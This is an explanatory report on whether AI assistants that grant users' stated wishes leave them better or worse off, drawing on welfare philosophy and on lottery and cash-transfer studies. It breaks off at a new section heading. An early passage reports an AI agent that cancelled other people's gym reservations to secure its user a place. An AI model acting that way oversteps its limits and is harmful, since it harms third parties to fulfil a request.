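# Would an AI that fulfils stated wishes leave people worse off?

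## What it means to be worse off after getting a wish

An AI assistant is a program that acts on requests made in ordinary language, such as requests to answer a question, write a document, search for something, or make a booking or purchase. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers rely heavily on human preferences when they train these systems, for example by giving users what their choices or clicks suggest they want. The question of whether getting what you want makes your life better is much older than AI. Philosophers discuss it as a question about welfare or wellbeing, and economists and psychologists have tried to measure the answer.

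Suppose an accountant in Leeds asks an assistant to get her a better-paid job in London. The assistant searches vacancies, rewrites her CV, drafts applications and rehearses interviews with her. Two months later she has an offer that pays a third more than her old salary, and the job matches both what she asked for and what she had in mind. A year later she works longer hours, sees her old friends every other month and cannot say whether she is glad she went. Did the assistant leave her better off?

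### Wishes granted as worded, and wishes granted as meant

Folklore about wishes mostly concerns a different problem. King Midas asked Dionysus to make everything he touched turn to gold, and his bread, his wine and his daughter turned to gold. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the mathematical version in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't constrain them. If people care about one of those other variables, as Midas cared about food, the result may be very bad.

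More careful wording helps only so far, because no speaker can list every exception in advance and listeners fill the gaps with common sense. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, illustrate this with an old joke from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. They want a benchmark for how far AI agents (assistants that act through other software, often without checking back) stray from what a reasonable person would have taken a request to mean. An agent may misread the request, and buy a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. Or it may read the request correctly but override whatever stands in the way. *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), by the same writers, describes an agent that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's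 reservations.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) supports work on closing the "instruction-intention gap" but doubts that this is enough, since a person's intention can itself be irrational or misinformed. If Midas could switch his touch on and off, he could have all the gold he intended without turning his food or his daughter into gold, but the gold still might not do him any good. One can tell the two problems apart by showing the wisher the result and asking whether this is what they meant. The Midas of the myth would say no, but the Midas who controlled his touch would say yes, even if the gold left him worse off. This second case is harder because an AI that understood his intention better would have done the same thing.

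### Four things an assistant could go by

A person's *stated want* is what she says she wants, in a request, an instruction or a rating. Her *revealed preference* is what her behaviour shows she prefers. Her *informed preference* is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Her *measured wellbeing* is how well her life is going according to a survey scale or a record of her feelings. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on official statistics, divides measured wellbeing into three parts: life evaluation, such as satisfaction with life as a whole; affect (feelings and emotional states); and a sense of worth, meaning and purpose.

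Writing on AI often slides between goals of this kind. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) complains that authors rarely deal explicitly with the difference between values and preferences, and that desires and intentions turn up as further candidates. The slide would be harmless if all of them pointed the same way, but in the accountant's case they need not:

- She says she wants the best-paid job in London.
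- Over the past year she has ignored three London recruiters and spent her evenings reading advertisements for jobs near her sister's house.
- If she knew what London rents and London hours would do to her week, she would want a senior post in Manchester. She would know that it would make her somewhat less content than staying put, and would want it anyway, because she cares about rising in her profession.
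- The change that would raise her life satisfaction most is a four-day week at her present firm.

An assistant would act differently depending on which of these it served. In the last case, it would send out no applications.

Her preferences are also hard to infer from her behaviour. Her silence towards the recruiters might show love of Leeds or a dread of interviews. Gabriel describes this as a general obstacle to learning from behaviour, because many possible goals could make the same action the best one, and choosing among them requires contestable assumptions about how rational people are. Even a correct inference might not reveal what is good for her. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions under which choices are more likely to differ from a person's real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing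 by third parties, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. A move meets at least three of these conditions if she has never lived in the city, a recruiter has talked it up, and the salary arrives at once while the lost friendships come later. The paper's evidence comes from savings and investment, so the list suggests where to look for mistakes but does not show that this choice was one.

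### What makes a life go well

Which of the four an assistant should serve depends partly on what welfare is. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorted theories of welfare into three families, a division that is now standard. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or developing one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them.

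For a hedonist the accountant's wish has no weight of its own. The job helped her if it brought a better balance of pleasure over pain than she would otherwise have had, and her having wanted it matters only so far as getting it pleased her. Records of affect come close to measuring this. (Opponents reply with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies perfect but unreal experiences, which many people say they would refuse.)

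If an objective list includes friendship and achievement, the move can leave her worse off even though she wanted it and enjoys it, because she loses friendships. It can also leave her better off even if she dislikes every week of it, because the work is a real achievement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* discusses a common complaint that such theories are elitist, since they seem to imply that things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them.

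Desire theories are the most favourable to an assistant that grants wishes. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) sets out the simplest version, on which getting what we want is good for us in itself. Most desire theorists would add that the stronger the desire, the greater the benefit. A person benefits when what she wanted comes about, even if she does not feel fulfilled. So if the accountant wanted the job for its own sake and her life satisfaction has not moved, a desire theorist can still say that she gained something, and no questionnaire about her feelings will refute that claim.

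But the qualification "for its own sake" excludes many wishes. Heathwood imagines someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a skiing trip coming up. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good. Most things people ask of an assistant seem to be like the snow, wanted only as a means to something else. The accountant may have wanted the salary for the deposit on a house. If London prices rise faster than her savings, the assistant has got her the salary but she still can't afford the house. She has gained nothing from her wish, though it hasn't harmed her yet.

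How, then, could a fulfilled wish do positive harm? If welfare is the satisfaction of actual desires, there is only one way: by frustrating other desires. Heathwood's example is a man who is dying for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become allergic to cherries. The obvious verdict is that eating the pie is bad for him, so the theory must be false. Heathwood answers that "good for him" has two meanings. Eating the pie is good in itself, because he very much wants it. It is bad all things considered, because it frustrates his desires not to be sick, to go on a hike, and so on into the future. With invented numbers, the pie might be worth 3, the sickness −5 and the lost hike −2, which leaves him at −4. (Other philosophers deal with the pie by counting only what he would want if he knew about the allergy.)

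The sum is harder to work out when desires change. Heathwood considers a person who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. Skydiving would satisfy the desire he held for years but frustrate his current one, and it seems plainly better for him to stay on the ground. But if he would then spend years regretting that he stayed, perhaps he should go. The accountant's desires could also change in the two months between her request and the offer, and a simple desire theory has no agreed rule for whether her past, present or future desires should decide.

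Parfit raises a deeper objection to theories that measure well-being by summing desires. He imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. From then on, the person wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is always available. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, and life otherwise continues as before. The person's moderate desire not to be an addict goes unmet, but a much stronger desire is met every day, so the theory implies that Parfit has made this person better off. He finds this implausible, and proposes counting only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. Another remedy is to count only desires for things a person finds genuinely appealing, and to exclude mere dispositions to pursue something, a distinction that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, take from Heathwood's later work.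 Without some such restriction, the theory would imply that a product benefits its users by giving them a daily craving and always satisfying it.

### Worse off than what?

"Better off" and "worse off" also need a comparison, and the right one is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise, rather than with the past. Suppose the accountant rated her life satisfaction at 6.5 out of 10 before the move and rates it at 6.2 three years later. If her old firm would have closed in the meantime and left her at 5.5, the job has made her 0.7 points better off, even though her rating fell. The most widely held philosophical account of harm uses this comparison, according to Carlson (2018) in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*. On that account, an event harms a person overall if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not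 occurred.

Nobody can observe how the accountant would have fared had she stayed in Leeds, so researchers have to estimate it from other people. A *randomised trial* assigns people by chance to receive something or not. This makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to what one group received.

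In a *panel study*, researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals, often every year, so they can see how each person's answers change before and after an event. But they don't control who experiences the event. People who move to London may differ from those who don't, or may have moved because their lives were already changing.

The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely a group's scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. Researchers also use the SD as a unit for the size of an effect. If life satisfaction has an SD of 2 points, a gain of half a point is 0.25 SD, which would move a person from the middle of the group past about a tenth of its members.

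People who say that granted wishes disappoint may mean that getting a wish does people no lasting good, that it leaves them worse off than before, or that it does them less good than another use of the same help would have. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others.

*No lasting gain* means that, some years on, the accountant is about as well off as she would have been without the job. Showing this takes a long follow-up with a comparison group and an estimate precise enough to rule out a gain worth having. A small study that fails to find a difference has not shown that there is none. Even if the finding is solid, the wish may have been worth granting, because wellbeing can be assessed over a whole life as well as at a moment, and two good years still count if she then returns to her old level.

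*A loss* means that she is worse off than in the same counterfactual. Fading cannot cause this, because an effect that wears off stops at zero. The job would also have to make her life worse in some way, for example through its hours, its effect on her friendships, or another plan it crowded out. One bad consequence is not enough, because a loss depends on the balance of good and bad effects. Carlson points out that someone who saves your life and breaks your leg in the process has harmed you in one respect and probably benefited you overall. A long commute could likewise harm her in one respect without leaving her worse off overall. Evidence of a loss would be a group whose wishes came true scoring reliably lower than a similar group whose wishes did not, preferably with chance deciding who was in which.

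*Less than another use* needs a different counterfactual, in which the same hours and money are spent on some other form of help. Suppose the job leaves the accountant at 6.8, where doing nothing would have left her at 6.5. The assistant has helped her. But if the same effort could have got her the four-day week and a score of 7.2, it has also passed up more than half of the available gain. People disagree about whether to call that harm. In Carlson's example, a host invites you to a party, and you enjoy it very much. Had he not invited you, someone else would have taken you to a concert you would have enjoyed even more. The standard account implies that the host harmed you, but many people find it obvious that he did you a good turn. For an assistant, it seems clearer to say that it helped, but less than it could have.

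The accountant's gladness cannot show whether this claim is true. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, where he would not regret either choice. If lack of regret proved that the chosen evening was better, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. One has to compare how glad he would have been in each case. A five-star rating after a fulfilled request is therefore weak evidence about how people would have rated a different kind of help, and a trial that compares an assistant with no assistance provides none. A trial could test the claim by randomly assigning people either to an assistant that carries out their requests or to one that spends the same effort differently, then measuring how both groups were doing months or years later.

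## What lottery studies found about winners' wellbeing

A lottery comes close to a randomised trial of a very common wish, the wish for more money. Everyone who buys a ticket wants to win, and chance decides who does. Researchers can estimate how winners would have fared without the prize by comparing them with people who bought just as many tickets and won nothing. Few studies made exactly this comparison, and much of the disagreement among them comes from the different comparisons they made instead.

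### The 1978 study

In the most famous of these studies, *Lottery winners and accident victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) compared only 22 winners of major prizes with 22 controls and 29 paralysed accident victims. Adaptation theory led them to expect that winning would raise happiness less than most people imagine. As The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* recounts, the researchers asked all three groups to rate their general happiness in the past, present and future, and how much they enjoyed several everyday pleasures.

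On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The gap of 0.18 between winners and controls was not statistically significant. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. The winners rated everyday pleasures lower than the controls did, at 3.33 against 3.82, and that difference was significant.

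The accident victims in the study, who were paralysed, were significantly less happy than the lottery winners and the controls. Their average rating was more than a full point below the winners' and 0.86 below the controls'. The popular claim that the study found winners and people with paralysis equally happy may have arisen because the victims' average was above the midpoint of the scale.

The claim that winners are no happier than anyone else has a better basis in the figures, but the study was too small to establish it. Take the SD as the unit. The average of 22 people's scores has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of 1/√22, or about 0.21 SD. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(1/22 + 1/22), or 0.302 SD. To count as significant, a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of clearing that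 bar, which is the usual standard for a reliable study, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So the smallest difference that two groups of 22 can reliably detect is

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.302 ≈ 0.85 SD.

That is a very large effect, enough to move someone from the middle of a group past about 30% of its members. If winning raised happiness by 0.25 SD, a study of this size would have had only about a one in eight chance of detecting it. Detecting it reliably would take around 250 people in each group.

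Kim and Oswald (2020), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, used a six-step happiness scale, like the one in the 1978 study, and found a standard deviation of about 1 point in Singapore. If the 1978 scores were similarly spread, the 95% confidence interval for the winners' advantage (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −0.4 to +0.8 points. The winners might therefore have been a good deal happier than the controls, or somewhat less happy.

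The winners and controls in the 1978 study also differed in ways other than winning. Kim and Oswald note that 32% of the winners had no educational qualifications, against 18% of the controls, and that the analysis did not adjust for this. They suspect that the winners who agreed to be interviewed were unrepresentative. No one measured the winners' happiness before they won. These weaknesses apply equally to the non-significant result on happiness and the significant result on everyday pleasures, which is the only part of the study that suggests winning made people worse off in any respect.

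### Following the same people before and after

A panel study avoids some of these problems. *Money and Mental Health* (Gardner and Oswald, 2005) used data from the British Household Panel Survey, which consists of annual interviews with the members of more than 5,000 households. Its measure was the General Health Questionnaire (GHQ), which has twelve questions on topics such as sleep, strain, concentration and confidence. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 36, and higher scores mean more mental strain. A healthy person typically scores between 10 and 13.

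The study included 137 wins of £1,000 or more. The largest was about £117,000, but the median was just under £2,000, so the results mostly concern modest wins rather than fortunes. These winners were compared with more than 26,000 yearly observations of people with no win and almost 5,000 of people with small wins, whose median win was £30. The small winners were the more important comparison group because the survey did not ask how often people played, and small winners had at least played.

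Strain among the larger winners fell by 1.22 points from two years before the win to two years after it, while it rose by just under 0.2 among small winners and people with no win. The difference of about 1.4 points (standard error 0.5) remained when Gardner and Oswald adjusted for age, income, health, marriage, work and education. In the year of the win, however, the larger winners' strain rose by about half a point relative to the others, and a year later it was barely lower than before the win. The estimate of that rise was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though Gardner and Oswald suggest that even a medium-sized prize may disrupt people's lives.

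The estimated gain, about 0.26 SD, seems large for a prize of typically £2,000. Gardner and Oswald note that being newly widowed, the worst effect visible in such surveys, raises strain by about 5 points. The estimated benefit of a prize two years later is therefore more than a quarter the size of the immediate harm from losing a spouse. The confidence interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 2.4 points, and small studies that reach significance tend to overstate effects, because they are more likely to reach it when chance inflates the estimate. Two other results fit poorly with the idea that the money caused the gain. Among the 137 winners, larger prizes did not bring detectably larger gains, and the estimated gain was bigger in richer households (1.9 points) than in poorer ones (1.0), although that difference could be due to chance. The finding is better evidence that modest wins did no lasting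 harm than that they improved wellbeing by this much.

Apouey and Clark (2009), in *Winning Big but Feeling no Better?*, used more years of the same survey and compared winners only with other winners. They left out people who reported no win because that group includes people who never gamble, and winners differed from the group in age, income, education and employment even before winning. Big winners and small winners are more alike. The average win was about £170, and only one winner in twenty got more than £500.

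Two to three years later, the bigger winners had better mental health and higher life satisfaction. The researchers estimated that winning £10,000 rather than £170 raised the chance of reporting none of the twelve GHQ problems by four percentage points. The effect was especially strong for three of the questions, including one about whether people had been able to enjoy their normal day-to-day activities. Brickman and his colleagues had asked about something similar, but their results pointed in the opposite direction.

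The winners' general health did not improve, however, and Apouey and Clark thought this might be because better mental health and worse habits cancelled out. A light smoker who won £10,000 rather than £170 was eight percentage points more likely to be smoking more afterwards, and a typical winner was four points more likely to be going out for a drink at least once a week. The published version of their work, based on more than 11,000 observations of winners between 1996 and 2008, came to the same conclusion. The extra smoking is relevant to this report because the harm comes from people using the money to do something they wanted to do. The drinking result is weaker, since the people who went out drinking most often before a win also tended to win larger amounts, perhaps because they gambled more.

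### A street of winners, and a German puzzle

The Dutch Postcode Lottery allows a cleaner comparison because each week it picks a postcode at random, and everyone there who holds a ticket wins cash and, in some cases, a new BMW. In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) could therefore compare winners with players elsewhere, and also study the winners' neighbours who had not bought a ticket. The earlier version of the paper, *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, reports that a postcode has about 19 households, about a third of the households in a typical winning postcode play, and the average prize was worth about eight months of income.

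Kuhn and colleagues found that six months after the win, winners were no happier than they would otherwise have been. Their neighbours were no less happy, though they bought more cars and did more work on the outside of their houses. People rated their happiness from 1 to 10 in a single question, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Kuhn et al. (2011)*. Kim and Oswald call the study's design strong and say it isn't easy to explain why it found no gain when their own study did. They suggest that the prizes may have been too small, or that sharing the luck with the rest of the street reduced its effect. Six months may also have been too soon to see a gain, if Gardner and Oswald were right about the delay.

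A 2008 study of a German panel with 198 winners makes the timing even harder to understand. It was written by Rainer Winkelmann and Andrew Oswald, who also co-wrote the British and Singaporean studies. In the World Database of Happiness, *Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)* lists an average prize of about €31,500 for winners of larger prizes and no significant change in their life satisfaction. Satisfaction with money rose only three years after the win. In Apouey and Clark's summary, Oswald and Winkelmann proposed that people enjoy their winnings only once they feel they deserve them.

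Eleven years later, in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, Oswald and Winkelmann studied more winners and found a different pattern. They report that wins, especially big ones, raised satisfaction with both income and life as a whole. According to Money, they started with 617 winners and narrowed these to the 342 who had won at least about $2,770. According to a reader's outline of the chapter, *Oswald and Winkelmann (2019) on Lottery Wins and Happiness* (2020), satisfaction with income rose about as much as it would after a 20% pay rise, and the effect faded within a couple of years. Life satisfaction followed the same pattern but changed less. The benefit therefore appeared after three years in the smaller sample, but had mostly faded by then in the larger one. A few hundred lottery winners are weak evidence for a theory of either delayed enjoyment or rapid fading.

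### Lottery-ticket bias

Nearly all of these studies share a problem with ticket spending. People who buy more tickets win more, so researchers who see only the prizes count many people who have lost money overall as lucky, and they underestimate the effect of a windfall. Kim and Oswald, who call this *lottery-ticket bias*, point out that nobody would expect a person to be happier for winning $1,000 if she had spent $1,000 on tickets. The bias can't account for the 1978 result, because the major prizes in that study were far larger than what anyone had paid for tickets, but it could account for weak results in surveys where most wins are small.

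To correct for it, they needed a survey that asked about tickets, so they persuaded the organisers of the Singapore Life Panel to add the questions. The panel covers citizens and permanent residents, mostly aged 50 to 70. Of the 5,626 people in the analysis, 52% had bought a ticket in the past year. These players spent an average of S$1,687 on tickets and won back S$353, a net loss of S$1,334 (a Singapore dollar was then worth 72 US cents).

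Kim and Oswald then estimated how life satisfaction, on a five-point scale, varied with winnings among people of similar age, education, family situation and employment. They used the natural logarithm of winnings, which assumes that doubling a prize has the same effect whether it starts at S$100 or S$10,000. The coefficient is the predicted change in life satisfaction when winnings are multiplied by about 2.7. It was −0.0010, indistinguishable from zero, before they controlled for ticket spending. Controlling for ticket spending raised it to 0.0031, with a standard error of 0.0015, which is just statistically significant. The same change raised the coefficient for happiness over the past 30 days from 0.0001 to 0.0062.

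However, the corrected equation added not only ticket spending but also a marker for whether a person played at all. When Kim and Oswald looked only at players, the coefficient was already 0.0014 before they added ticket spending, and 0.0030 afterwards. More than half of the shift therefore seems to come from no longer comparing players with people who never gamble, and the rest from accounting for ticket spending. Both corrections are sensible, and most earlier studies could not make them.

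The same logic may explain an oddity in Apouey and Clark's published results, where below-average prizes seemed to go with lower life satisfaction. The British lottery returns only about half of what people spend, and much of that goes to a few people who win very large prizes. Someone who wins a small prize has therefore usually spent more on tickets than she has won.

Kim and Oswald conclude that a windfall predicts a "substantial" improvement in wellbeing. Is it substantial? A logarithm cannot take a value of zero, so they entered "no win" as S$0.00001. The predicted difference between winning S$353 and winning nothing is then

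0.0031 × [ln(353) − ln(0.00001)] = 0.0031 × (5.87 + 11.51) ≈ 0.054 points.

Life satisfaction in the sample had an SD of 0.75, so this is a gain of 0.07 SD. (Spreading the average over only the 43% of players who won something gives a typical win of about S$820, which barely changes the result.) The same calculation for happiness gives 0.10 SD. Even these small effects depend on an arbitrary choice. Two-thirds of the predicted gain comes from the step between a thousandth of a cent and one dollar, which nobody would notice. Going from S$353 to S$3,530 adds only 0.007 points.

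Kim and Oswald also ran a version that avoids the logarithm by sorting prizes into bands, and it gives a more informative answer.

| Comparison | Method | Life satisfaction, points | In SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S$353 against no win | Logarithm | 0.054 | 0.07 |
| S$3,530 against S$353 | Logarithm | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Up to S$1,000 against no win | Bands | 0.020 (not significant) | 0.03 |
| S$5,000 to S$10,000 against no win | Bands | 0.257 | 0.34 |
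| Over S$10,000 against no win | Bands | 0.260 (not significant) | 0.35 |

If the estimate is accurate, "substantial" describes the effect of prizes of S$5,000 to S$10,000, but not of the wins most people had. The estimated gain from those larger prizes is a third of an SD, again surprisingly big for a sum equal to between 8% and 16% of the average household's annual income, and the confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.46 points. The study does show that failing to account for non-players and the number of tickets people buy can hide a real benefit. Kim and Oswald add that gains seemed to persist into the following year.

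### Sweden, five to 22 years on

Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini studied larger prizes, used a better comparison and followed up much later. In 2016, they surveyed Swedish lottery players about prizes from 1994 to 2011. *Association Between Lottery Prize Size and Self-reported Health Habits* (Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist, 2020), a second study of the same people, describes how they built the comparison.

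Some respondents subscribed to a monthly lottery called Kombi. The economists matched each large winner with four people of the same age and sex who had won nothing and had bought the same number of tickets in the month of the win, so that differences in ticket buying would not bias the comparison. The other respondents had won a place on a television show through a scratch card called Triss and drew their prize on the show. The economists compared those who had faced the same set of possible prizes but drawn different ones. Most Kombi prizes were worth around $150,000 after tax. Lump sums on Triss ranged from $7,000 to just over $900,000, and prizes that Triss paid in monthly instalments were worth up to almost $1.6 million.

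Östling and colleagues approached 4,820 people, and 69% replied, on average about ten years after the draw. The letter did not mention lotteries, so winners had no cue to say how well things had turned out. The researchers found no sign that people with larger prizes were more or less likely to reply. They published their analysis plan before they saw the answers, which kept them from choosing whichever measure gave the most interesting result.

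Large winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing. Lindqvist, quoted by the Swedish Institute for Social Research, called it striking that the effect was still there ten years after the win. The winners also rated themselves slightly happier, but neither that difference nor any difference in mental health was significant. They were much more content with their finances, but no more or less content with their health or their relationships with friends and family. Most still had a substantial part of the money, despite stories of winners going bankrupt. Many had cut their working hours, which Lindqvist thinks may be one source of the extra satisfaction.

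Lindqvist guesses that satisfaction rose more clearly than happiness because people asked about happiness think of how they feel at the moment, whereas satisfaction is more about having what one can reasonably demand of life. This fits the distinction between life evaluation and affect, and it matters for judging a granted wish, because a winner can correctly believe that her life has improved and yet be in much the same mood from day to day. The estimate for happiness was still positive, but any effect was probably smaller than the effect on satisfaction and may have been zero.

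The effects were also small relative to the prizes. Östling and colleagues found that satisfaction with finances, where one would expect the largest effect, rose by 0.067 SD for each $100,000 won, with a confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.091. At that rate, a typical Kombi winner would gain 0.10 SD. By their calculation, $100,000 is equivalent to about $6,000 a year for twenty years. The Singapore estimate for prizes of S$5,000 to S$10,000 is about five times the Swedish figure for $100,000, for less than a tenth of the money. Some of the gap may be real, since Singapore respondents were asked about wins in the past year, before much of the effect could fade, and about life as a whole. But the gap is so wide that the Singapore estimate is probably too high. The Swedish researchers said in an interview with Stockholm University that buying happiness, or at least life satisfaction, is "quite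 expensive".

The Swedish and British results differ on mental health and on smoking and drinking. British winners had better mental health two years later, and an older Swedish study by Mikael Lindahl, reviewed in *Income, Self-Rated Health, and Morbidity*, also linked winnings to fewer symptoms of poor mental health. The newer Swedish survey, by Östling and colleagues, found no significant improvement. Apouey and Clark found that winners smoked and drank more, but Östling and colleagues found no effect on either habit and could rule out effects above 0.05 SD for each $100,000. Their confidence intervals were at least eight times narrower than those of earlier surveys of winners' health, so their results deserve more weight where the two conflict about the long run. But their survey began five years after the most recent win, so it could have missed a temporary early rise in wellbeing or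 smoking.

### What a prize has in common with other wishes

The Swedish comparison is useful here because everyone in it had taken part in a lottery. Presumably they all hoped for a large prize, and chance granted that wish to some of them. The winners had higher overall life satisfaction, and still did more than five years later. None of the larger studies found winners less satisfied or less happy on balance. These results are strong evidence against the idea that getting rich by luck typically leaves people worse off. They also count against the claim that winners gain nothing lasting, at least for life satisfaction. Some winners may still have been harmed, because an average gain of a few hundredths of an SD is compatible with many people having been better off losing.

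But money is an unusual thing to wish for because it is so easy to exchange for other things. Kuhn and colleagues report that the vast majority of Dutch winners of a BMW turned it into cash, presumably because they wanted other things more. Someone who wishes for money and is disappointed by one way of spending it can try another. The accountant who asked for a job in London can't exchange it at full value for a four-day week in Leeds. If people often misjudge which particular job, house or partner will suit them, a lottery win gives them a chance to correct the mistake, so lottery studies will tend to miss it.

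A prize also comes without obligations, whereas the accountant had to work for her extra salary. Östling and colleagues list this among the limits of their own work, noting that lottery money is always a gain, is unearned, and usually comes all at once. Lottery-ticket bias is a reminder to count what the person gave up to get the money, since even a prize's benefit depends on that. With most other wishes, people give up more, the losses are harder to see, and many of them come after the wish is granted.

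These studies also cannot settle whether a fulfilled desire is good in itself. They recorded what people won and how they felt, but not how badly they had wanted to win or what they had wanted the money for. No lottery randomly assigns people to either a prize or some other help of equal cost, so none can show whether the money did less good than another use of it would have. In the Stockholm University interview, the researchers compare money with marriage, saying that an unmarried person would have to win several million to become as happy as a married one. But they add that married people may simply be different people, and that marriage may not be what makes them happier.

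The winners were not representative of everyone who has wishes. The Swedish winners were 48 on average when they won, and they live in a country with universal health care and a strong welfare state. The Singaporean winners were mostly over 50. Lotteries don't select winners by need, and few of these winners can have needed the money for food or housing.

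## Cash grants and other wishes granted by chance or experiment

Programmes that give cash to poor households do select people by need, and researchers have tested many of them in randomised trials. The sums are far smaller than most of the Swedish prizes, but the recipients start with much less. Wishes for things other than money are harder to study because researchers cannot assign jobs or divorces at random, though a migration ballot and an online coin toss came close to random assignment.

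### Cash for poor households

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) averaged the results of 45 studies of 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. An average of two years after the payments began or arrived, recipients had slightly better wellbeing and mental health than people who got nothing, a statistically significant difference. Larger payments did more good, whether size was measured in absolute terms or relative to what recipients had earned before.

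Orkin and Ridley, in *Psychology and Cash Transfers*, review several such analyses and put the gain from cash transfers at 0.13 to 0.18 SD for happiness or life satisfaction and about 0.1 SD for mental health. They think the best evidence on a single programme probably comes from large trials of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives substantial lump sums to households in East Africa. Those trials found gains of 0.07 to 0.24 SD in happiness and life satisfaction. Measured in SDs, cash seems to do more for poor people in poor countries than lottery wins do for people in rich ones.

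These gains fade, but slowly. McGuire and colleagues estimated that doubling a household's income raises wellbeing or mental health by 0.2 SD in the first year and that the effect then shrinks by 0.02 SD a year. On a straight line it reaches zero after ten years. The total benefit is the area under that line,

½ × 10 years × 0.2 SD = 1 SD-year,

which is the same as being a full SD better off for one year. The second half of the line is mostly guesswork, though, since few studies have followed people for more than five years. Orkin and Ridley expect evidence by 2030 from a trial that pays people monthly for twelve years.

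Recipients might also exaggerate their wellbeing out of gratitude, or to keep the money coming. One team tested for this by telling some respondents it expected them to report more depression and others less, and the answers did not change. In two trials, people said they felt better, but the researchers found no effect on cortisol, a hormone linked to stress. Orkin and Ridley, however, consider cortisol a poor measure of wellbeing. Suicide figures, which don't depend on questionnaire answers, fell by 18% in Indonesian districts as a cash programme reached them.

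How the money helps is less clear. *Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) studied 3,365 extremely poor households in Malawi, in villages assigned at random to receive regular payments or not. After a year's worth of payments, caregivers in the households that received them were more satisfied with their lives and more likely to expect a better future than caregivers in the other households. The researchers tested whether extra spending, more reliable food, resilience or hopefulness explained the rise in wellbeing, but none did so alone.

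### A $10,000 gift and $1,000 a month

*Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) tested a much larger one-off gift in both richer and poorer countries. Anonymous donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries. Pinker's *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* reports that recipients had three months to spend the money, and that the psychologists spent six months surveying them and 100 people who had received nothing.

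The gifts substantially increased happiness, and the gains remained at six months, three months after the spending deadline. The gains were three times larger in the lower-income countries, but were detectable even among people with household incomes of up to $123,000. This suggests that the benefit continued after the money was spent, though six months is too short to show whether it lasts.

The threefold difference between countries depends on how people use the scale. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, praise the experiment but point out that nobody knows how feelings translate into reported numbers. If people who already report 8 out of 10 are reluctant to go higher, a richer person may report a smaller rise than a poorer person whose feelings improved just as much. This makes it harder to tell which group gained more,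 but it doesn't undermine the finding that both gained.

A trial in the United States produced a less encouraging result. OpenResearch, a nonprofit research organisation, gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Baggott (2024), in *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, puts the recipients' average household income at $29,000 a year, so the payments raised it by about 40%. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found large but short-lived improvements in stress and in people's ability to afford food. They found no improvement in mental health after the first year, and by the second year they could rule out even very small improvements.

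Recipients were still getting $1,000 every month when the gains disappeared. A spokesperson for OpenResearch, quoted in Basic Income Today's *How much is $1,000 a month worth?*, pointed to inflation and other economic conditions. But inflation affected both groups. It could have closed the gap between them only by reducing what $1,000 would buy, and prices would have had to rise enormously to wipe out the whole benefit. It seems more likely that recipients got used to the money, or that the comparison group's lives improved for other reasons.

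The gains may last longer in East Africa and Malawi because poorer recipients put more of the money into things that keep producing income. Orkin and Ridley report that people can invest an extremely high share of the money, higher than the share they invest from their ordinary income. The studies also measured different things, which may explain some of the difference. The American result concerns stress and mental health, and lottery winners in Sweden gained in life satisfaction without a significant gain in mental health. Romero et al. (2021) found an average effect of 0.115 SD in low- and middle-income countries and 0.067 SD in high-income ones, but warn that part of the difference arises because the programmes differ.

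The payments also had effects that mental health scores don't measure. OpenResearch emphasises that recipients had more freedom to make decisions that suited them, and they were 4.4 percentage points more likely to move to another neighbourhood. A desire theorist would say that a person who wanted to move benefited from moving, even if her stress stayed the same.

### Does sudden wealth ruin people?

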